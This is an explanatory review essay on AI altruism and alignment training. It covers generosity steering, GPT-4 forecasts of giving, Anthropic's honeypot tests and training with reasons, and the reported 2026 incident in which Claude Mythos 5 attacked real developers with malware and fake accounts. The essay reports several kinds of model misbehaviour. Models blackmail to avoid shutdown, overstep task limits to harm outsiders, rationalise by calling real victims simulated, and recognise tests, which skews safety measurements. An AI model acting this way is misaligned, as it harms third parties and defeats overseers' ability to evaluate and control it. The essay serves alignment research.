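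But the shared cause may be a norm of equal division rather than generosity. In the Ultimatum Game, the researchers also had the model play the person who accepts or rejects an offer, and state the smallest offer it would accept. The "generous" direction raised this minimum, whereas caring more about the other player would lower it. A norm of equal division explains both results, since it implies giving about half and refusing much less than half. It would also explain why positive steering in the Dictator Game moved gifts towards 50 per cent rather than towards 100 per cent.

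Alternatively, the directions may simply make the model write larger numbers. Zhang and colleagues tested this with three reasoning puzzles that have numerical answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $12 together, the bat costs $10 more than the ball, and the model has to give the price of the ball, which is $1. Steering hardly changed the answers. This rules out a crude effect on all numbers, but each puzzle has one correct answer, and the model may have been too confident in its answers for slight steering to change them. Steering could have more effect on how much money the model shares, because that question has no correct answer.

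A stricter control would be a decision that has many reasonable answers and involves no other person, such as how much of $100 to invest in a risky asset. Zhang and colleagues did steer the model in choices like this, but they included these choices because generosity may be related to attitudes to risk and delay, rather than as controls.

The way the features were found also limits the conclusion. Zhang and colleagues told a model to play a generous or a selfish character, so the features may represent what such characters do, which a model could learn from stories and economics papers, rather than any generosity or selfishness in the model itself. Ma's experiments are another reason for caution about roles, because giving models human-like identities did not reliably produce human-like gifts, and the effects followed no clear pattern across models. Zhang and colleagues also studied only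 one small model from 2024, and nobody has shown that the features work the same way in frontier models.

Researchers could test whether the direction represents concern for the recipient or a norm of equal division by varying the recipient's need, as psychologists do with people. They could tell the model that the other player is rich or has just lost their savings, then add the same direction in both cases. It should raise gifts more for the player in need if it represents concern, and have about the same effect in both cases if it represents a norm of equal division.

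### Predicting how generous people are

Capraro and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict how people would play the same game. This tests prediction and altruism together, because predicting people's choices requires judging how much weight they give to themselves and to others. They gathered instructions from 108 experiments in 12 countries and had GPT-4 estimate how 1,000 people would choose in each experiment.

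In one experiment, people could take any number of $1 bills from an envelope containing ten, and a stranger received the rest. GPT-4 estimated that, of 1,000 people, 200 would take everything, 300 would leave something but less than half, 350 half, 100 more than half but not all, and 50 all of it. If the gifts in the "less than half" and "more than half" groups are spread evenly over the possible amounts, the average predicted gift is $3.75.

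Across the 94 standard experiments, GPT-4 predicted that people would give away an average of 42.4 per cent of the money, but they gave 30.6 per cent. Its estimate was too high in 74 of the experiments. Guessing Engel's average of 28 per cent every time would have come much closer to the overall average.

GPT-4 did get the general shape right. It predicted that people would cluster at giving nothing, half or everything, but it got the size of the groups wrong:

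| Gift | Predicted share of people | Actual share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.3% | 34.7% |
| Half | 15.7% | 25.9% |
| Everything | 21.6% | 8.5% |

It also predicted some effects of changing the game. It predicted that fewer people would give when they could also take money from the stranger, and that the word "steal" would produce the most generous choices. This suggests that it used the content of the instructions rather than repeating one estimate. But its numerical estimates were far off. It predicted an average gift of about 18 per cent in the games with a "take" option, where people on balance took money, and predicted that 37 per cent would "boost" the other player, when only 5 per cent did.

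Memory of published results doesn't seem to have helped GPT-4. Its errors remained when Capraro and colleagues looked only at papers that were online before 2021, and so could have been in its training data. A later version of their study, *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models* (2025), found the same optimism in GPT-4o. Both models are now old, and these results don't show how well current models would do.

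Capraro and colleagues suggest two causes. The training text may describe people as kinder than they are, or training on human feedback may have favoured flattering statements about human nature. Another possible cause is that the same norm of fair division influences both the models' gifts and their forecasts, since many models split money about equally when they play the game themselves. A generous person can give half while expecting most people to give less.

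Zhang and colleagues' method could test whether a model's predictions of other people's giving are separate from its own giving. Researchers could add the "generous" direction to Llama's activity while it predicts how 1,000 strangers will divide $100. If the forecast rose along with the model's own gifts, the direction would represent something about how money is divided in general. If only the model's own gifts rose, that would be better evidence of a disposition of the model's own.

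## Training a model on the reasons for good conduct

If a model really has a disposition to treat people well, it should also treat them well in situations unlike its training examples. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic tested what kind of training gives Claude such a disposition. They compared examples that only demonstrate good conduct with examples that also explain why it is good.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

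The tests came from a study Anthropic had published a year earlier. In one, a model works as an email assistant at a fictional company. The emails it reads show that an engineer called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the shutdown. Researchers call this kind of test a honeypot because it offers the model a tempting but unethical option.

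In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used three honeypots, scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22 per cent of cases on average. Its pretraining ended before Anthropic published the scenarios, so its pretraining data could not have included descriptions of them.

These tests measure whether a model refrains from harm, which isn't enough to show altruism. A model that declines to blackmail Kyle leaves him no better off than if it had never read his emails. It does accept its own shutdown, which may or may not be a loss for it. But restraint doesn't require concern for the other person. Someone who leaves a stranger's wallet on a café table may be honest, afraid of getting caught or just not interested. Failing the tests is more informative than passing them, because a model that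 aimed at people's good wouldn't harm them to protect itself or finish a task.

Kutasov and colleagues considered whether Anthropic's training had accidentally rewarded this behaviour. They concluded that the main problem was that nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chat, without the tools that an agent uses. In an unfamiliar setting, the model apparently fell back on what it had learned from predicting text, including science fiction in which AIs turn against people. A version of the sabotage test supports this explanation, because the model misbehaved much more often when its instructions gave it a name other than Claude.

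### Examples with and without reasons

Training the model on similar dilemmas, the obvious remedy, lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. The researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of dilemmas, then kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined the unethical option, about 30 million tokens in all, for fine-tuning. Selecting examples with the reward model from preference training worked even less well.

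The researchers then added a passage to the instructions Claude followed when writing the examples. The passage described Claude as, for instance, deeply opposed to deception and willing to leave final decisions to people. They deleted it before training, so the new model saw only the answers. These answers contained more ethical reasoning, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3 per cent.

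The assistant behaves correctly in both sets of examples, but it explains its ethical reasons more fully in those with the added passage. In one example without the passage, an assistant that assesses damaged boats refuses to sabotage a rival system. It gives its integrity as a reason, but most of its answer is about boat safety. In one with the passage, an assistant tempted to alter performance data lists its obligations, notes that the change would falsify records, and plans to object openly to how its employer is judging it. The passage may also have changed the answers in other ways, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the reasons caused the improvement.

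### Advice to people with dilemmas

In the most efficient training data, the user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automatic defences should be allowed to affect more than 10 per cent of the network without human approval. The limit was set after an automatic response cut off 47,000 customers. Claude recommends finding out why that response went wrong, and suggests automating steps that are easy to reverse and requiring human approval for serious ones. It declines to name a new limit.

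The researchers produced these conversations in six steps:

1. They divided Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, into short sections.
2. Claude invented situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem and a fair amount is at stake.
3. Claude drafted the user's message.
4. Claude reviewed the message and improved it.
5. Claude answered it, with added instructions to follow the constitution.
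6. Another copy of Claude read the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4:

| Further training | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, correct conduct (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning (30 million) | about 3% |
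| Test-like dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning (85 million) | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the rewriting in step 6 | 19% |
| Advice to users, all six steps (3 million) | about 1% |

Three million tokens of advice therefore did as much as about 85 million tokens of dilemmas that resembled the test. Leaving out step 4 made no clear difference, but leaving out step 6 removed most of the benefit. The situations and questions were the same with and without step 6, so the improvement must have come from the content of the answers. This is better evidence than the comparison between the two sets of dilemmas, although rewriting may have made the answers clearer or more careful as well as better reasoned.

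The advice conversations also posed a moral problem similar to the one in the honeypot tests, though their format was very different. The researchers began with a summary of the behaviour that worried them, which was a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its interests, and had Claude pick out principles relevant to it. In many of the conversations, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight.

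### Why test-like training did not carry over

Kutasov and colleagues also used an automated audit to test the trained models for a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on test-like dilemmas did not improve the audit results. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour.

The test-like dilemmas all have much the same structure, in which the assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. A model can score better by learning to recognise this structure and decline, without changing its behaviour in other situations, much as a network can get familiar sums right from a memorised table.

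Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on dilemmas of this kind, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training examples, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues consider the method risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer in general.

Including reasons does not fully explain why advice worked better. The larger set of test-like dilemmas also included ethical reasoning, but it improved the audit results less than the advice did. The kind of situation in which the reasons appear probably matters too.

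### Documents and stories

The researchers next tried to teach the constitution more directly. Claude wrote stories in which AIs behave well, and documents discussing the constitution in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. The researchers trained a model on these texts before its chat training. The stories were not specifically about blackmail, and many described ordinary but difficult conversations.

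After training on a large collection of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, because they cover only blackmail and come from models that had received only a small amount of general chat training.

Models learned the constitution less well when Kutasov and colleagues turned the same documents into questions and answers. The researchers suggest that models have learned to pick up facts from documents, whereas a chat example full of unfamiliar claims may teach a model that assistants make things up. They are less sure why the stories helped. About 12,000 of the stories narrate an AI's thoughts as it sets boundaries, deals with self-criticism or stays calm, but any stories about kind AIs might work just as well.

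A model could also learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. To check for this, the researchers compared several experimental models. Those that remembered the constitution better also followed it more closely when answering open questions and blackmailed less often. This is encouraging, but the models had read different amounts of text, and more reading could have improved memory and conduct separately. Models, even Claude Opus 4.5, also answered differently when the researchers asked "what do you think" instead of "what does Claude think", which suggests that they had not fully adopted the values as their own.

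### Identical examples, different values

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) explains why examples of good conduct may not be enough. Any set of examples fits several principles, and the examples don't determine which one a model will learn.

They showed this with training examples that expressed preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone with these preferences might favour affordable things, or American things, or might just like certain cheeses. The researchers wrote two specifications, documents that describe how a model should behave. One explained the preferences by affordability and the other by attachment to America. In midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, they trained one copy of a small Llama model on texts about the first specification and another on texts about the second.

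Both copies then received the same fine-tuning on cheese. The copy trained on texts about affordability preferred cheaper art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The effect was weaker in models trained on the texts but not on the cheese examples.

The earlier reading had therefore changed the model's inductive bias, but the experiment doesn't show that either copy understood why its value was worth having. The method would presumably instil a bad principle as easily as a good one.

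Li and colleagues also tried midtraining on dilemmas in which an email agent learns that its company may replace it. Their specification explained how fear of termination can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were simple conversations with no tools. These are the average rates of misbehaviour for two open models:

| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
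|---|---|---|
| Before either kind of training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on answers with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining on the specification, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Fine-tuning on up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning brought Qwen3-32B's rate close to zero with or without midtraining, but the midtrained model needed far fewer examples.

### Reasons or a broader pattern

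These results have two plausible explanations. The model may have understood a reason, such as that blackmail harms its victim, and applied it in a new setting. Or the richer text may have taught it a broader statistical pattern that happens to cover the tests.

The second explanation depends on the fact that a language model's own words affect what it writes next. In a typical transcript from before the advice training, the model calls blackmail an "ethical gray area", stresses its goal and makes the threat. After the training, it lists five options, describes blackmail as manipulative and decides to accept the shutdown. In written text, a condemnation of an option is seldom followed by a decision to choose it. Training that makes the model more likely to condemn blackmail will therefore make it less likely to blackmail anyone, whether or not it understands what is wrong with doing so.

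The best evidence that the model grasped reasons is how far the training generalised. Training on advice to a person about a power grid changed what the model did when it was itself under threat and could use tools. A memorised response to honeypots can't explain this, but a general habit of writing about ethics before acting could.

Other results fit the statistical explanation better. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools to chats in which users made harmful requests. The tools were never useful, and the requests stayed the same, yet models trained on these chats improved faster on the honeypots. If a model had grasped why it should refuse a harmful request, neither a list of unused tools nor being called Claude in its instructions should have made much difference. These results show that surface features had a large effect, but they don't prove that the model grasped nothing,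 because people's conduct also depends on irrelevant features of a situation.

One part of the midtraining study nearly separates the explanations. Li and colleagues wrote two equally long extensions of the same five rules, one adding the reasons for each rule and the other adding more detailed rules. Both reduced misbehaviour, so part of the benefit came from having more guidance of any kind.

The reasons had a larger effect on how often a model reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20 per cent of cases with only the five rules, 12 per cent with the more detailed rules and 2 per cent with the reasons. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6, 2 and 0 per cent. This suggests that the content of the reasons matters as well as the amount of text, though a model could still learn that content as a pattern.

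A better test would combine this comparison with the cheese experiment. Researchers could train two models on identical refusals to blackmail, but explain to one that blackmail hurts its victim and to the other that blackmail rarely works. They would then try cases in which the reason and the usual cues come apart:

| New case | Learned that blackmail hurts people | Learned that blackmail rarely works | Learned only to avoid the usual cues |
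|---|---|---|---|
| The threat is certain to work | Refuses | Makes the threat | Refuses |
| Kyle asks the model to send the same private emails to his own lawyer | Sends them | Sends them | Refuses |

If both models behaved as in the last column, the different reasons would have had no effect beyond adding text. If the models behaved differently from each other when the threat was certain to work, each would have learned something from the reason it was given. On Beckmann and Queloz's graded account, this difference would be some evidence of principled understanding, and testing more varied cases would show how far that understanding extended.

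### Moral facts hidden among irrelevant ones

A model that can apply a moral reason must also notice when the reason is relevant. *Language Model Moral Competence*, MINT's review of moral tests for language models, describes a 2025 study by Kilov and colleagues that tested whether models can do this. They divided moral competence into five abilities: finding the morally relevant facts, weighing them, connecting them with reasons, reaching a coherent judgement, and recognising when information is missing.

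In the study's first experiment, models and people without special training in ethics assessed standard vignettes from published collections. The models generally did better, and GPT-4o scored significantly higher than the people on four of the five abilities. In the second experiment, the researchers wrote new scenarios that mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded words. Several models did significantly worse than the people on these scenarios, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ability to find the relevant facts dropped sharply.

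A standard vignette might begin, "A nurse steals painkillers from a patient." The word "steals" and the shortness of the text make it obvious what matters. If the same fact appeared as one missing dose in three pages of ward records, the reader would have to notice it first. The model doesn't have to do this with ordinary vignettes, or with much of the advice data, because a user who asks for advice usually explains the dilemma. The honeypots are a little harder, since the model has to find the affair in the emails, but an affair and an imminent shutdown are hard to miss.

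MINT also reports a study by Nunes and colleagues of how well abstract moral values predict judgements about concrete cases. The values explained 17 to 38 per cent of the variation in people's judgements, compared with 1 to 10 per cent for GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. In another study, by Jin and colleagues, models deciding when it was right to break a rule relied heavily on the literal rule and on particular words instead of the rule's purpose.

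The review goes beyond the evidence in concluding that language models have learned what defensible moral conclusions sound like without having the processes that produce them in people. The models did worse on harder cases, which shows that their ability is limited but not that it is absent. They also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may well find hidden facts more reliably. The method is still useful because it separates recognising a moral problem from answering a question about one.

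### An attack on real people

In July 2026, a model behaved much as in the honeypots, but towards real people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. In the worst run, the model tried to get malicious code into a software project whose developers had nothing to do with the test, and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

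The circumstances were unusual. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model had internet access and that its usual safeguards against hacking were off. The model affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. Constantin's *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026) adds that a mistake in the instructions had ruled out the intended solution, so the model could hardly succeed within the rules.

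Even so, the incident is evidence about the training methods. Kutasov and colleagues wrote in May that Anthropic had used them on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Mythos 5 came out in June, so it had probably received this training too.

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated. If it had good reason to believe this, the attack would be weak evidence of its attitude to real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident without internet access, with a simulator supplying the responses. On long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary. The researchers stopped the original run just before the model submitted the code, edited the summary, and then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

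Researchers added up to 16 pieces of information stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would do harm and was not allowed. But its behaviour didn't change. With all 16 additions, it continued attacking or preparing to attack in every run.

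The researchers then added a section that explicitly told the model not to attack, and the attack continued in only 3 of 25 runs. The prohibition had a large effect on the model's behaviour, but the reason for it, that a real person would suffer, had no measurable effect. A helper who cared about the maintainer would have stopped on learning that the maintainer was a real person.

In many of the replays, Mythos 5 went on to treat the maintainer as simulated, so it may not have believed the additions. But its arguments for this were poor. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked it whether the maintainer was real, in 90 per cent of its answers it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign of a simulation, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 12 per cent, it gave the date, 2026, as evidence that its surroundings were artificial. The researchers identified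 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that would let the model carry on.

They call this "motivated reasoning" and suggest that training may have rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion helps them finish a task. They admit that their evidence for this explanation is indirect, because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model. The explanation would fit Kutasov and colleagues' caveat that teaching a model good reasons doesn't stop other parts of its training from rewarding bad behaviour. The motivated reasoning also resembles a case in the midtraining study, where a model used sound safety rules to defend a harmful act.

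The gap between what Mythos 5 said and what it did may have another cause. A direct question about harm points the model to the fact that matters, as an ordinary vignette does. During a long technical task, the model had to raise the question itself, and it often didn't. Across the models tested, only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs with attacks contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people. The gap also depends on the question asked. Several other models attacked after stating that doing so would hurt real people, but when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear for just three Claude models. Like self-ratings of altruism, answers to direct questions are a poor guide to what a model will do.

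### Awareness of being tested

To find out whether the behaviour was an isolated case, AISI's researchers generated 100 simulated hacking tasks in which a model could attack an outsider. They also classified what models wrote when they held back:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
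| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or not allowed |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. In most cases, GPT-5.5 did not attempt the attack because it identified no way to carry it out, so its score is not good evidence of restraint.

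The newer Claude models look much better than Mythos 5, and Constantin reports that Anthropic found a similar improvement in its own replays. But the newer models also recognised more often that somebody was testing their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2 per cent of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better conduct rather than better recognition of tests.

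Suppose two models each attack in 60 per cent of the runs in which they don't suspect a test, and never attack when they do. If one suspects a test in 2 per cent of runs and the other in 90 per cent, their measured attack rates will be about 59 per cent and 6 per cent. The second model looks ten times safer, but the two are equally dangerous in real work that they don't mistake for a test. A model would have to suspect a test in 99.5 per cent of runs to get its measured rate down to 0.3 per cent in this way. That is a high proportion, but it is possible because one automated process generated all 100 tasks.

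Researchers can't easily solve this problem with secrecy, as Batson's group did, because the model may recognise the test. Counting how often a model mentions being tested isn't enough either. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Such a model might also recognise a test without saying so.

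A model's belief that its surroundings are fake can also distort results in the opposite direction. GPT-6 Astra described its tools' responses as fabricated in 89 per cent of its runs. If it actually believed the victims were fictional, its rate of 32 per cent may overstate how often it would harm real people. But researchers can't just discard such results, because Mythos 5 also described its victims as simulated when they were real.

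One remedy is to monitor models at work as well as testing them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes doing this during training and deployment, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. Monitoring avoids artificial scenarios, but serious temptations may be rare in ordinary work. Researchers could also try an intervention like those on Othello-GPT. If they could find the internal activity that represents being tested, they could suppress it and see whether attacks became more common. If attacks stayed rare, the improvement would probably be real.

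### How far good conduct carries over

In the same December update, Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey, a colleague of the researchers who reported the successes in May, was writing with seven more months of evidence. These claims don't contradict their measurements. Advice did carry over to the honeypots and the audit, but neither involved a long, difficult task with no permitted solution.

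Other work shows that poor generalisation is not inevitable. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods against ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. The agents tuned their methods on public benchmarks, which risked the same narrow improvement as training on test-like dilemmas, but the best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits and on larger models. Researchers already knew how to measure these faults, whereas few people had thought to test whether a model would attack a stranger's software project to finish an exercise.

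Safe conduct may not require human-like reasons. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that an AI with quite alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. The replays give this view some support, because an explicit instruction stopped most of the attacks. But somebody had to foresee the attack to forbid it. Unlike a person who understands why harming strangers is wrong, Mythos 5 needed a separate instruction for each way of doing it.
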